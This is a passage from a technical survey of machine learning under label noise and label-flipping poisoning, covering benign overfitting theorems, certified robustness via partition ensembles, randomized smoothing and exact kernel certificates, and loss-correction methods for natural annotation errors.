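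Neither the number of steps nor the error bound depends on the width, so the theorem holds for networks that could memorise every label. This is an advantage over the kernel theorems, but the constants are large. With a leak of 0.1, which Frei and colleagues use in their experiments, the bound for separated inputs is at least 40 × OPT. If 1% of labels are wrong, that is at least 40%, before adding the term that contains γ. For log-concave inputs, the √OPT bound is also worse than the constant multiple of OPT that specialised halfspace algorithms achieve.

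One experiment shows how much of the robustness comes from the network's limitations. Frei and colleagues drew points from two round clusters on either side of a line, flipped every label in a strip around the line, and flipped 10% of the rest at random. When the strip held about 16% of the points, bringing OPT to 25%, a network with 1,000 hidden units learned an almost straight boundary and ignored the strip.

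A network with three hidden layers had lower error on the given labels and came close to the best possible classifier of any shape, which reproduces the flipped labels in the strip. If we treat those labels as an adversary's work, the deeper network learned the corruption and would be wrong on roughly 16% of clean data. Frei and colleagues regard the result as a success because their theorem measures error against the given labels. For a user who wants to recover the original labels, it is a reason for caution about extending the theorem to deeper networks.

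### Memorising wrong labels without harm

Early stopping and single-pass training both aim to avoid memorisation. But under suitable conditions memorisation may do no harm, a phenomenon called benign overfitting. *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2022) proves this for two-layer networks trained until they fit every label, including a constant fraction that an adversary has flipped.

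Their inputs come from two clusters, one for each class, with centres at μ and −μ. Each input is its cluster's centre plus its own random part with p entries. When p is large, the random parts of different inputs are almost perpendicular. If p is a million and each entry has size about 1, the squared length of a random part is about 1,000,000, but the inner product of two of them is typically only about 1,000. Training can therefore fit a wrong label through that input's random part and barely affect the outputs at other inputs, including new ones, which have their own random parts.

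The wrong labels also push against the shared direction μ, but the correct labels outweigh them there if few enough labels are wrong. Frei and colleagues prove that the output-layer gradients of any two examples stay within a constant factor of each other throughout training, so training does not concentrate on the wrong labels even though they have the largest losses.

The result bounds the trained network's error on clean labels by 2·exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cp)) for a constant C, which is close to zero if the clusters are far enough apart. Concentrating the wrong labels on one small group does not help the adversary here, because the data have only two clusters, each with half of the inputs.

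The conditions exclude most real data sets. The number of input features must exceed n² times a logarithm and a constant, where n is the number of training examples. For CIFAR10, n² is 2.5 billion, but each image has only 3,072 features. Even ignoring the logarithm and the constant, that would allow only about 55 training images. The tolerated fraction of wrong labels is constant but may be tiny. With a leak of 0.1, the factor between the gradients in the proof is at least 1,600, so correct labels must outnumber wrong ones by more than 1,600 to 1 for the argument to work. Frei and colleagues left open whether a network can overfit benignly when it has more examples than input features.

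#### Benign overfitting in transformers

Several papers extend the analysis to attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much weight each input token gets. In their models, one or a few tokens carry the signal and the rest are noise. *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention* (2024) proves that benign overfitting occurs in a model with one attention unit exactly when the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the dimension is large enough.

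*Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism* (2024) illustrates three outcomes with synthetic data. When noise dominated, the model fitted the wrong labels by attending to irrelevant tokens, and test accuracy was 87%. When signal and noise were balanced, it fitted the wrong labels but still reached 100% test accuracy, which is benign overfitting. When the signal was strong, it did not fit the wrong labels. The theory also predicts that, at a fixed signal strength, training on fewer examples can cause benign overfitting in a model that would otherwise not fit the wrong labels, because a small set of wrong labels is easier to memorise.

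*Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (2025) derives a boundary between benign and harmful overfitting that depends on the signal-to-noise ratio and the number of examples but not on the flip rate. The experiments cover flip rates from 0.1% to 20%. The flip rate must matter at some point, since labels that flip half of the time carry no information. These papers show that attention can memorise randomly flipped labels harmlessly in very small models. They do not show that a language model trained on an adversary's labels would do the same.

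### A network drawn at random from those that fit

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, October 2026) gives a risk bound for deep networks against an adversary who sees the inputs and then changes any m labels. Instead of training a network, the learner draws one uniformly at random from all ReLU networks of width W and depth D that have parameters between −M and M and fit every given label, right or wrong. (A ReLU unit is a leaky ReLU unit with a leak of zero.)

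The main assumption is that a much smaller network, of width w and depth d, gives the correct class for every input by some margin. The drawn network's error on clean labels is then, with high probability, at most on the order of

W(wD + m)/n,

up to logarithms and a factor for the small network's stability. With m = εn wrong labels and a suitable depth, this comes to about Wε. The adversary has no limit per cluster, the networks may be deep, and the bound concerns correct labels.

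#### Bolting on a memory

The small correct network cannot be an outcome of the draw, because it does not fit the wrong labels. Madhow and Wang therefore add a memorising part to it. For each wrong label, this part contains a bump that is zero except when the input's first feature lies in a very narrow interval around that example's value. Inside the interval, the bump adds just enough to the scores to produce the wrong label. Each bump takes four ReLU units, and the bumps are spread over the layers, so memorising 500 wrong labels in ten layers takes about 200 extra units per layer.

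The intervals must be so narrow that no two training inputs share one. With 50,000 examples and a 95% success rate, they are about 3 × 10⁻¹² wide if the feature is spread evenly over an interval of length 1. The parameters must then be as large as 3 × 10¹¹, but M affects the bound only through a logarithm. The first feature of a photograph would not work, because a pixel takes only 256 values. The proof also works with any fixed weighted sum of features that has a bounded density.

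The combined network fits every given label, is still correct on almost all new inputs, and is narrow, with a width of u units. A network of width W can closely copy it in a vast number of ways by using u units in each layer and switching the others off with strongly negative offsets. The weights leaving a switched-off unit can then have any value. With W = 1,000 and u = 10, each layer has a million weights, and only the 10,000 that leave the ten working units are constrained. These near-copies therefore take up a small but not negligible share of the parameter space, about q^(−uWD) for some number q.

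A bad network, meaning one that is wrong on a fraction t of clean inputs, rarely fits the data. It agrees with all n − m unchanged labels with probability at most (1 − t)^(n−m), which is at most e^(−t(n−m)). The proof multiplies this bound by the number of ways to choose the m changed labels. When tn is much larger than uWD log q, the bad networks that fit occupy far less space than the near-copies, so a random draw almost certainly avoids them.

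The memorising part appears only in this argument, and the drawn network may fit the wrong labels in some other way. But it explains the factor W in the bound. Memorising each wrong label takes four units, which constrain about 4W weights, so εn wrong labels constrain about 4Wεn weights, and dividing by n leaves a multiple of Wε. The factor may reflect this way of counting more than any real harm from width.

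#### How much the bound guarantees

For a network of width 1,000 with 1% wrong labels, Wε is 10, so the bound is vacuous. The logarithm adds a further factor of at least 12 when n = 50,000. Even without the logarithm, the bound would be informative at this width only if the corruption rate were below 0.1%.

Narrower networks do not help much, because the theorem requires enough width for the memorising part. With two classes, the width must be at least 12, so at ε = 0.1 the bound is above 1 for every network the theorem covers. More data does not help either. Madhow and Wang obtain the Wε rate at a particular sample size, about 370 examples for ε = 0.01, 95% confidence and a shallow correct network, and they point out that the guarantee eventually worsens with the logarithm of n.

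The learner is also infeasible to run. The obvious way is to draw parameters at random until a network fits every label, but the share of parameters that do so is exponentially small. Madhow and Wang acknowledge this and chose the learner to separate what the architecture contributes to generalisation from what gradient descent contributes. They also extend the theorem to a draw that favours networks with lower cross-entropy loss, which they consider a more realistic model of training. That draw is still limited to networks that fit every label, and the bound grows as the preference for low loss gets stronger.

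## Certificates that a prediction would survive a number of label changes

A certificate with radius r guarantees that if at most r training labels were changed, a particular prediction is still the one that the clean labels would have produced. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) introduced certificates for label changes. It gives loans and parole as examples of decisions that call for a guarantee to each individual. A bound on average error doesn't provide one, because a rejected loan application may be among the errors the bound permits.

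The user calculates the radius from the labels at hand, which may already be corrupted. This works because if the given labels differ from the clean ones in at most r places, the clean labels are also within r changes of the given ones. But published certified accuracies come from clean training sets, and an attack can reduce the radius. Suppose a prediction would survive any 100 changes to the clean labels and an adversary changes 70. The prediction stays the same but may now survive only 30 more changes, in which case a user who wants to guard against 70 changes can't certify it. To guarantee a certificate for r changes after r labels have been changed, a prediction needs a radius of 2r on the clean labels.

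Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, since a classifier that always answers "cat" has an unlimited radius on every input. It can be pessimistic because it lets the adversary change a different set of r labels for each test image. A real attacker must choose one set for all test images, so accuracy under any single attack is at least the certified accuracy.

### Voting across separate parts of the data

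If each label can influence only one of many models, an adversary must change many labels to overturn the models' vote. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training set into k parts, train one model on each part, and return the class with the most votes. In their label-only version, they sort the images by pixel values and deal them out to the parts in turn, so changing a label never moves an image to another part. They also fix the order of the examples and the random seeds, because the proof requires each model to be a deterministic function of its data.

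Suppose the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂. One changed label affects one model. In the worst case that model switches from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the gap by two. After r changes the gap is still at least n₁ − n₂ − 2r, so the winner keeps its place as long as this is not negative. The radius is therefore

r = (n₁ − n₂)/2, rounded down,

if the winner also wins ties. If ties go to the runner-up, one subtracts 1 from the gap first. With 1,000 models, 700 votes for "cat" and 200 for "dog", the gap is 500 and the certificate covers 250 changes, or 249 if "dog" would win a tie. No vote among k models can have a radius above k/2.

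The derivation makes no assumption about the data or the network, but each model is trained on only a fraction of the labels. Levine and Feizi partly compensate by letting every model use all the images without their labels. For CIFAR10 they train one network with SimCLR, which teaches it to recognise altered copies of the same photograph and needs no labels. Each of the k models is then a linear classifier on that network's features. The table gives their CIFAR10 results. The median radius is the number of label changes at which half of all test images are still correctly classified and certified.

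| Models | Labels per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius | Highest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 | 25 |
| 250 | 200 | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 | 500 |

Going from 50 models to 1,000 lowers accuracy by less than two points and multiplies the median radius by almost 16. Much of this result is due to the features, which the models share and which are learned from the whole training set without labels. When Levine and Feizi also let the adversary insert and delete images, the models could no longer share features learned this way. Fifty networks trained from scratch then reached 70.16% accuracy and a median radius of nine insertions or deletions, while 1,000 networks reached only 44.52% accuracy. In the label-only case, the adversary can influence only a linear layer on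 top of the features. This is legitimate under agnostic label corruption, where the inputs are trustworthy, but the certificate applies to a different kind of training from the usual one.

The radii are also small compared with the corruption rates in other branches of the field. A radius of 392 is 0.8% of CIFAR10's labels. At ε = 0.1 the adversary may change 5,000 labels. A vote would need at least 10,000 models to certify a radius of 5,000, so each model would have five labels from which to learn ten classes.

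Certificates can cover far more label changes on easier tasks. On MNIST's ones and sevens, a specialised version of the method classified 95.5% of test images correctly and certified all of those predictions against 5,952 changes to the 13,007 training labels. Presumably the features already separate the two digits almost perfectly, so the labels are needed only to identify which group is which.

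*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves on the basic scheme by using each training example in several models instead of one. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if the most data-efficient learner needs m clean examples to get an input right, no defence with n training examples can tolerate more than on the order of n/m corrupted ones. A partition ensemble can train n/m models on m examples each, so if the conjecture holds, the ensemble is already within a constant factor of the limit, and improvements such as finite aggregation can gain only that factor.

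#### Where there are too few labels to divide

Some data sets have so few labels that splitting them leaves each part almost nothing to learn from. Graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, usually train on few labelled nodes. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, tried the partition method on Cora-ML, a citation graph with seven classes. Splitting the 40% of nodes available for training into 281 parts leaves about four labels in each. Even with 80 parts, accuracy was only about 40%, compared with 78.77% for a single network trained on all the labels.

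To remedy this, they let each model extend its own small set of labels. The method first spreads labels along the graph's edges to neighbouring nodes and trains a network on the result. It then adds the network's most confident predictions to the labels and trains again. Every label a model adds is derived from the labels in its own part, so a changed label still affects only one vote and the formula for the radius stays the same. Gosch and colleagues use the same approach against attacks on the graph's edges, dividing up the edges and adding predicted ones. They report consistently larger certified radii than plain partitioning on several benchmarks, with competitive accuracy.

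### Adding random noise to the labels

Rosenfeld and colleagues' method uses label noise as a defence. Conceptually, it trains a very large number of two-class classifiers, each on a copy of the training set in which every label has been flipped with probability q, and takes a majority vote. An adversary who changes a few labels beforehand has limited influence, because the noise could have produced the same training sets anyway.

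To turn this into a radius, Rosenfeld and colleagues compare the noisy training sets that come from the clean labels with those that come from the corrupted ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, grows by (1 − 2q)·log((1 − q)/q) with every changed label. If the winning class has a share p of the votes, a divergence below ½·log(1/(4p(1 − p))) can't turn that majority into a minority. The radius is the largest whole number r with

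r ≤ log(1/(4p(1 − p))) / (2(1 − 2q)·log((1 − q)/q)).

If 99% of the classifiers agree and q is 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.92, so the certificate covers no label changes. At q = 0.4, the same agreement certifies 19 changes. But classifiers are much less likely to agree when 40% of the labels are flipped, so the user has to choose a q large enough to certify some changes but small enough that the classifiers still mostly agree.

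Large radii require agreement too close to total to measure by training networks. By this formula, certifying 175 changes at q = 0.12 requires the losing side to get less than one vote in 10²³⁰. If someone trained a million networks on noisy labels and all of them agreed, the result would certify only three changes with 99.9% confidence. Rosenfeld and colleagues also derive a tighter formula, but it certifies only about twice as many changes, so training networks still couldn't certify large radii.

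They therefore restrict the method to linear models that minimise squared error on fixed features. The score of such a model on a new input is a weighted sum of the training labels, α₁y₁ + … + αₙyₙ, and the weights depend only on the inputs, so random flips add independent random terms to the score. The Chernoff inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of independent terms is far from its mean, gives a bound on the losing share, however small that share is. The method trains no noisy copies, and its certificates hold with certainty.

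On CIFAR10, again with SimCLR features, half of the test images were correctly classified and certified against 175 label changes, while Levine and Feizi later reached 392. On Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, an attacker could change more than 99% of an undefended network's predictions with at most 23 label flips for each. The smoothed classifier was guaranteed to classify 81.3% of the test images correctly under the same number of flips. Smoothing lowered accuracy on clean data. On MNIST's ones and sevens, the smoothed classifier's accuracy was 94.5%, against 99.1% for the undefended network. On all ten digits, it was below 60%, according to Levine and Feizi.

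Smoothing by subsampling avoids the restriction to linear models. If each model trains on 100 examples drawn at random from 50,000, and an adversary has changed 100 labels, about 82% of the models train on none of the changed labels. The attack can therefore move at most about 18% of all votes from the winner to the runner-up, so a lead of 37 percentage points is safe. For the same lead, a partition ensemble of 500 models with 100 labels each would certify 92 changes. The two approaches are about equally strong here, but with random samples the user must estimate the vote shares, so the certificate holds only with high confidence.

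Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine subsampling with noise in the labels, the training inputs and the test input. They pair runs that draw the same examples before and after an attack and group the pairs by how many changed examples they contain. They then bound the divergence within each group and add the bounds, weighted by each group's probability. The resulting certificate is a region instead of a single radius, covering combinations of how many training examples an adversary may alter, how far each may move, and how far the test input may move. The framework recovers several earlier certificates exactly, and its new experiments go beyond label corruption to adversaries who make limited changes to the inputs.

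### Exact radii for very wide networks

The formula for partition ensembles assumes that a single wrong label can change any model's vote. That may be realistic for a model trained on 50 labels, but a model trained on 5,000 should withstand more. Finding out how many more requires analysing how the trained model depends on its labels.

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, did this for very wide networks with a method named LabelCert. They use a known equivalence. An infinitely wide network trained with a soft-margin loss, which penalises examples that are misclassified or too close to the boundary, makes the same predictions as a support vector machine whose kernel K is the network's neural tangent kernel. With labels of +1 and −1, the prediction for an input x is the sign of

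α₁y₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙyₙK(x, xₙ).

Training chooses the weights α, each between 0 and a cap C, based on the labels, so an adversary who changes the labels y also changes the α's. Sabanayagam and colleagues replace the training problem with the equations its solution must satisfy, then rewrite every product of unknowns using extra variables that can only be 0 or 1. The result is a mixed-integer linear programme, for which good solvers exist, and solving it shows whether any r label changes would flip the prediction. Because no step is approximate, LabelCert gives the true radius of the infinitely wide network, whereas the earlier methods give only lower bounds for the models they certify.

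In the worst case the programme takes exponential time, but in practice it can handle a few hundred labels, which is enough for many graphs. On the Karate Club network, a small social network often used as a test case, changing one label can cut the accuracy of a standard graph network by 50%. Replacing the network's non-linear units with linear ones made it much more robust. Sabanayagam and colleagues also certify all the test nodes together against a single attack. On every data set they tried, most architectures had a range of medium-sized attacks over which changing more labels did little extra damage.

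#### When training becomes a weighted vote

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, found a condition that makes the problem easy. The cap C is inversely related to a penalty on the size of the last layer's weights, so a small C means a strong penalty. Suppose that C times the sum of |K(xᵢ, xⱼ)| over all j is at most 1 for every training example i. The training problem minimises a function of the α's whose derivative with respect to αᵢ is

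yᵢ · (α₁y₁K(xᵢ, x₁) + … + αₙyₙK(xᵢ, xₙ)) − 1.

No α can exceed C, so the first term is at most 1 and the derivative is never positive. Raising αᵢ therefore never increases the function, and training raises every α to C whatever the labels are. The common factor C doesn't affect the sign, so the prediction is a vote in which each training label is weighted by its input's similarity to x. For this to hold with 50,000 examples and kernel values around 1, C would have to be 0.00002 or less.

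Let S be the winning side's lead in such a vote. Changing a label with weight a from the winning side to the other reduces the lead by 2a, so the adversary needs labels whose weights add up to more than S/2. The smallest such set consists of the heaviest labels, because no other set of the same size has a larger total. Sorting the labels by weight and counting down the list therefore gives the exact radius. This method, ScaLabelCert, takes little longer than the sort.

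Suppose 100 labels have equal weight and the vote is 60 to 40. The lead is 20, and each change reduces it by 2. Ten changes produce a tie and the eleventh flips the prediction, so the certificate covers 10 changes. (LabelCert counts a tie as an error and would certify 9.) Now suppose the winning side still has a total weight of 60, but ten of its labels weigh 3 each and the other fifty weigh 0.6 each. The adversary must change labels with a total weight above 10. Four heavy labels are enough, so the certificate covers only 3 changes. A prediction that depends mostly on a few very similar training examples is easier to overturn.

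With more than two classes, each class's score is the total weight of the labels that name it. An adversary who wants "dog" to overtake "cat" gains most from relabelling cats as dogs, which lowers one score and raises the other, but can also relabel birds as dogs. If a third class overtakes "cat" first, the prediction has already changed, so we can calculate how many changes each rival needs to beat the current winner. The radius is one less than the smallest of these numbers.

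The same procedure works for wide networks trained on squared error with a penalty λ, where the weights come from a matrix formula that does not depend on the labels. It would also give exact radii, without adding noise, for the linear models that Rosenfeld and colleagues smooth, because their scores are also weighted sums of labels. However, the formula requires a 50,000 by 50,000 matrix for CIFAR10, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues used this version only on smaller datasets or on parts of the data.

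#### What the condition costs

Forcing every α to the same value removes most of what training normally does. A support vector machine usually gives weight only to the examples near the boundary, but here easy examples get the same α as informative ones. Mohgaonkar and colleagues point out that the model is a form of weighted nearest-neighbour classification. Their CIFAR10 network has no non-linear units and takes SimCLR features as input, so it computes a linear function of features that another network learned without labels.

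They acknowledge that such a small C may not give the best accuracy on clean data. When they varied C in cross-validation, accuracy was constant across the range where the condition holds, and they describe it as competitive with the accuracy at larger values. They compute the median radius over correctly classified images only, so a classifier that is right half of the time could have the same median as one that is always right.

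The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. In a network whose narrowest layer has w units, the output differs from that of the support vector machine by at most a constant times (ln w)/√w, with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. If the constant is 1, this bound is 0.22 for 1,000 units and 0.014 for a million. The error matters most where the certificate is tightest, because the lead may be close to zero after r well-chosen label changes. A user could require the lead after r changes to exceed the error, but would need to know the constant.

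On CIFAR10, a single model of this kind trained on all 50,000 labels has non-trivial certified accuracy up to 1,000 label changes (2%), while Levine and Feizi's ensembles cannot certify any image beyond 500 changes. On MNIST's ones and sevens, a single wide network trained on squared error still has about 80% certified accuracy at the number of changes where the best ensemble of such networks has none.

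### Combining exact radii in an ensemble

Mohgaonkar and colleagues' method, EnsembleCert, also uses the exact radii to improve the certificates of partition ensembles. For every model and every class, they calculate how many label changes would make that model vote for that class. An adversary can close the gap between the winner and a rival class by two votes if it switches a model from the winner to the rival. Switching that model to a third class closes the gap by only one, but often takes fewer label changes. Switching a model from a third class to the rival also closes the gap by one. Finding the combination of switches that overturns the result with the fewest label changes is a knapsack problem, solvable in time proportional to the square of the number of models.

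Suppose ten models vote 7 to 3 between two classes and the winner also wins ties. An adversary must flip three of the winner's votes to change the prediction, so the vote formula certifies two label changes. If the seven models on the winning side would need 20, 25, 30, 30, 40, 40 and 50 label changes to switch, flipping the three easiest takes 75 changes in total, and the certificate covers 74.

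With more than two classes, it is hard to compute exactly how many labels must change to make a model predict a particular class, so EnsembleCert uses upper and lower bounds, which are nearly equal in the experiments. Certifying one CIFAR10 image takes about 5 seconds with 50 models and nearly 2 minutes with 500.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues use these certificates to question whether splitting the data into many parts is worthwhile. With wide networks trained on squared error and a strong penalty (λ = 100), ten models certified a median of 219 label changes on CIFAR10, and 1,000 models certified 173. On MNIST with λ = 0.1, 12 models certified 356 changes and 1,200 models certified 82. Splitting the data into more parts trains each model on fewer labels. If the models are already robust, this can lower the certified number of changes by more than the additional votes raise it.

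How the median radius changes with the number of models depends on the penalty λ. At λ = 0.01 on CIFAR10, a few wrong labels could flip the prediction of even a model trained on a large part of the data, and the median radius grew almost in proportion to the number of models. The trend changed somewhere between λ = 1 and λ = 5. For models trained with the soft-margin loss and a small C, the number of parts made little difference on CIFAR10 until the parts became very small.

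The median of 219 is well below the 392 that Levine and Feizi reported for 1,000 linear classifiers, although both teams used features from the same pretrained networks. Levine and Feizi's median is also stricter, because it includes the images that the ensemble gets wrong. With 1,000 parts, counting exactly how many label changes it takes to flip each model's vote adds almost nothing to the vote formula, so the gap between 173 and 392 must come mainly from the models. Strongly penalised models trained on 50 labels each presumably agree less often. The experiments make a good case that the vote formula underestimates the robustness of small ensembles, but none of the small ensembles beats the best large one at the median.

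### Following the parameters through training

The certificates for wide networks apply to an idealisation, but *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) certifies networks of ordinary size trained by SGD. The method keeps a range for every parameter that contains any value training could reach on any permitted version of the data. At each step, it calculates the range of possible predictions, then the range of possible gradients, and then the new parameter ranges. After the last step, it certifies a prediction if every network with parameters in these ranges makes that prediction. The guarantee assumes fixed starting parameters, data order and settings such as the step size.

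The toy cat classifier from the start of the report shows how this works and why the ranges become too wide. It had one parameter, w, starting at 1, with a step size of 0.5 and a batch of ten cats with x = 2. If an adversary may change one label per batch, w lies between 1.019 and 1.119 after the first step. If the next batch is the same, training can bring w as low as 1.034, when each batch has one wrong label, or as high as 1.216, when both batches are clean. Interval arithmetic finds the range of gradients over all values of w and combines it with the range of w itself, so it pairs the lowest w with a gradient that can occur only at the highest w. The resulting range, 1.016 to 1.234, is about a fifth too wide after two steps, and the excess carries into every later step.

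Real networks have further sources of slack:

- The ranges treat the parameters as independent, although training moves them together.
- The method picks the worst r examples separately for each parameter, while a real adversary must use the same r examples for all of them.
- It allows r changes in every batch, so a certificate against r changes in the whole data set is valid but pessimistic.

Sosnin and colleagues also describe versions that track dependencies between parameters with linear constraints or mixed-integer programming. These give tighter ranges, but the mixed-integer problems are NP-hard and must be solved during training. When an adversary can replace whole examples, the ranges would be unbounded, so the method clips every entry of each example's gradient to a fixed size. The certificate then holds only for networks trained with the same clipping.

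Mohgaonkar and colleagues compared ScaLabelCert with an earlier version of the interval method on CIFAR10. For the interval method, they trained a linear layer on SimCLR features for two epochs and calculated its parameter ranges. ScaLabelCert had higher certified accuracy at every clipping level they tried. However, the two methods certified similar but not identical models, and only the interval method certified a trained network.

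The interval method can also supply the per-model bounds that EnsembleCert needs. For each model, Mohgaonkar and colleagues raised the number of permitted label changes until the interval certificate failed, and used that number as a lower bound on the changes needed to switch the model's prediction to any other class. With a few finite-width linear models on CIFAR10, this gave substantially higher certified accuracy than the vote formula. The repeated checks were too slow for them to try larger ensembles.

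## Practical methods designed for natural labelling errors

If an adversary may change 40% of CIFAR10's labels, no deterministic classifier can in general guarantee an error below 80%. Human annotators have produced a set of CIFAR10 labels of which 40.2% are wrong. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, trained a linear classifier on those labels, and it classified 95.71% of clean test images correctly. The gap between this accuracy and the worst-case limit is the main argument for building methods around annotators' errors. Annotators mostly confuse things that look alike, and their errors are scattered rather than placed where they do the most harm, as an adversary's would be.

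Testing a trained network on trustworthy labels can also provide a guarantee. Suppose someone trains a network on bad labels, by any method, and then tests it on 10,000 images that have trustworthy labels and were not used in training. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured error is within 1.4 percentage points of the true risk with 95% confidence. This bound applies to deep networks and assumes nothing about how the training labels went wrong. But it covers only the network tested, not one trained on another data set, and like any bound on average error, it does little to limit the error on rare inputs.

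### Errors that cancel out

In an early study, *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) showed that deep networks can learn despite extreme random label noise. They kept MNIST's correct labels and added up to 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one. At the highest noise level, about 11 labels in 101 were right, compared with 10.1 expected by chance, yet a four-layer convolutional network still reached 91% accuracy. On CIFAR10, accuracy was over 85% with ten random labels per clean one.

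Random labels push the network towards every class about equally, so their effects largely cancel and the network can learn from the small surplus of correct labels. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels (22,000 labels in total) when there were ten random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 (510,000 in total) when there were 50. When Rolnick and colleagues skewed the wrong labels towards particular classes, accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the right one.

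Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) calculated this tipping point in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*. If wrong labels are spread evenly over c classes, accuracy holds until a fraction (c − 1)/c of the labels are wrong, which is 90% for ten classes. If all the errors in a class go to one other class, the tipping point is 50%.

Errors that depend on the input can do harm at much lower rates. On synthetic data, accuracy fell significantly with only 10% to 20% of labels wrong when the errors were on typical members of a class, far from its boundary with other classes. Errors on ambiguous examples near the boundary did less damage. Annotators presumably mislabel ambiguous examples more often, but relying on this requires an assumption about where the errors fall as well as how many there are.

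### Correcting the loss with flip rates

Suppose that 20% of cats carry the label "dog" and 20% of dogs the label "cat", at random. Write ℓ(cat) and ℓ(dog) for the ordinary loss under each label. Backward correction looks for new losses, ℓ′(cat) and ℓ′(dog), whose average over the flips equals the loss under the true label:

0.8 ℓ′(cat) + 0.2 ℓ′(dog) = ℓ(cat)

0.2 ℓ′(cat) + 0.8 ℓ′(dog) = ℓ(dog)

Multiplying the first equation by four and subtracting the second gives

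ℓ′(cat) = (4ℓ(cat) − ℓ(dog))/3,

and ℓ′(dog) follows by swapping the names. If the network gives a cat photograph a 90% probability of "cat", the ordinary losses are 0.105 and 2.303, and the corrected ones are −0.627 and 3.035. Four fifths of the first plus one fifth of the second is 0.105, as it should be.

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended this to any number of classes. They put the flip rates in a matrix T, with one row per true class and one column per given label, and multiply the list of losses by the inverse of T. At a flip rate of 49% in the two-class case, the multipliers 4/3 and −1/3 become 25.5 and −24.5, so chance variation in the labels outweighs the training signal. The corrected loss for a given label also falls towards minus infinity as that label's predicted probability approaches 1, so a network that can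 memorise its training labels can keep lowering the loss by doing so.

Their other version, forward correction, changes the predictions instead of the loss function. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, the probability that the given label is "cat" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and training compares this probability with the label. A network that is certain of "cat" then has a loss of only 1.61 when the label is "dog". Forward correction did better than backward correction in their experiments.

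Patrini and colleagues prove that each corrected loss, averaged over the whole noisy distribution, has the same minimiser as the ordinary loss on clean data. The proofs require a known, invertible matrix T and label flips that depend only on the true class. If a tenth of all cats are labelled "dog", T is the same whether the mislabelled cats are a random tenth or all the Siamese. In the second case, the corrected network still learns that Siamese cats are dogs.

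The proofs also do not cover limited data, where correction matters most. With unlimited data, a network with enough capacity would rank the right class first without correction, as long as the right label was still the most common one for every input. Patrini and colleagues acknowledge that high-capacity models should not need correction in principle. They expect it to help because real training sets are finite, but that is an empirical claim.

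In practice, T also has to be estimated. Patrini and colleagues train a network on the noisy labels and, for each class, find an input that the network confidently assigns to it. They use the network's probabilities for that input as the class's row of T. This works if every class has some unmistakable examples and the network has learned the noisy label frequencies accurately.

*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) found that forward correction with an estimated matrix can fail badly. On MNIST with 20% uniform noise, it had the highest accuracy of the seven methods compared, 98.80%. With 45% pair flips, its accuracy was 0.24%. A result so far below chance suggests that the estimated matrix swapped each class with its usual wrong label.

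#### A small trusted set

A few reliable labels largely solve the problem of estimating T. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018) first trains a network on the untrusted labels. Averaging that network's predictions over the trusted examples of each class gives the corresponding row of T. A second network then trains on both sets, with forward correction only on the untrusted examples.

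They averaged the error over eleven strengths of corruption, from no labels affected to all of them. On CIFAR10, with 5% of the data trusted and each class's errors going to one wrong class, their method's average error was 6.6%, compared with 53.3% without correction, 38.6% for Patrini and colleagues' method and 39.6% for a network trained on the trusted images alone. This result is less surprising than it looks. If every class is relabelled as a different wrong class, the labels are as informative as correct ones once the mapping between classes is known, and 2,500 trusted images are enough to work it out.

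The attack that relabels every cat as a dog is harder to undo because it makes the rows of T for cats and dogs identical. T then has no inverse, and the untrusted labels cannot help separate the two classes. The network would have to learn the difference from only the cats and dogs with trusted labels.

### Losses that uniform noise leaves unchanged

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid estimating anything. They call a loss symmetric if its values under all k possible labels add up to the same constant C, whatever the network predicts. Suppose each label is wrong with probability η and every wrong class is equally likely. If the loss under the true label is L, the losses under the other labels add up to C − L, so the average loss under noise is

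(1 − η)L + η(C − L)/(k − 1) = ηC/(k − 1) + (1 − ηk/(k − 1))L.

Noise adds a constant to the clean loss and scales it by a fixed factor. This factor is positive when η is below (k − 1)/k, so the same parameters minimise the clean and noisy losses. The result does not require knowing η, and it holds for any network architecture and input distribution.

The 0–1 loss is symmetric but cannot train a network. The mean absolute error, which for classification amounts to 1 − p, is also symmetric, because its values over all k classes always add up to k − 1. Cross-entropy is not symmetric. With ten classes, its values add up to 23.0 if the network spreads its probability evenly, and to 61.2 if it puts 99% on one class and spreads the rest evenly. Uniform noise therefore penalises confident predictions when the network is trained with cross-entropy.

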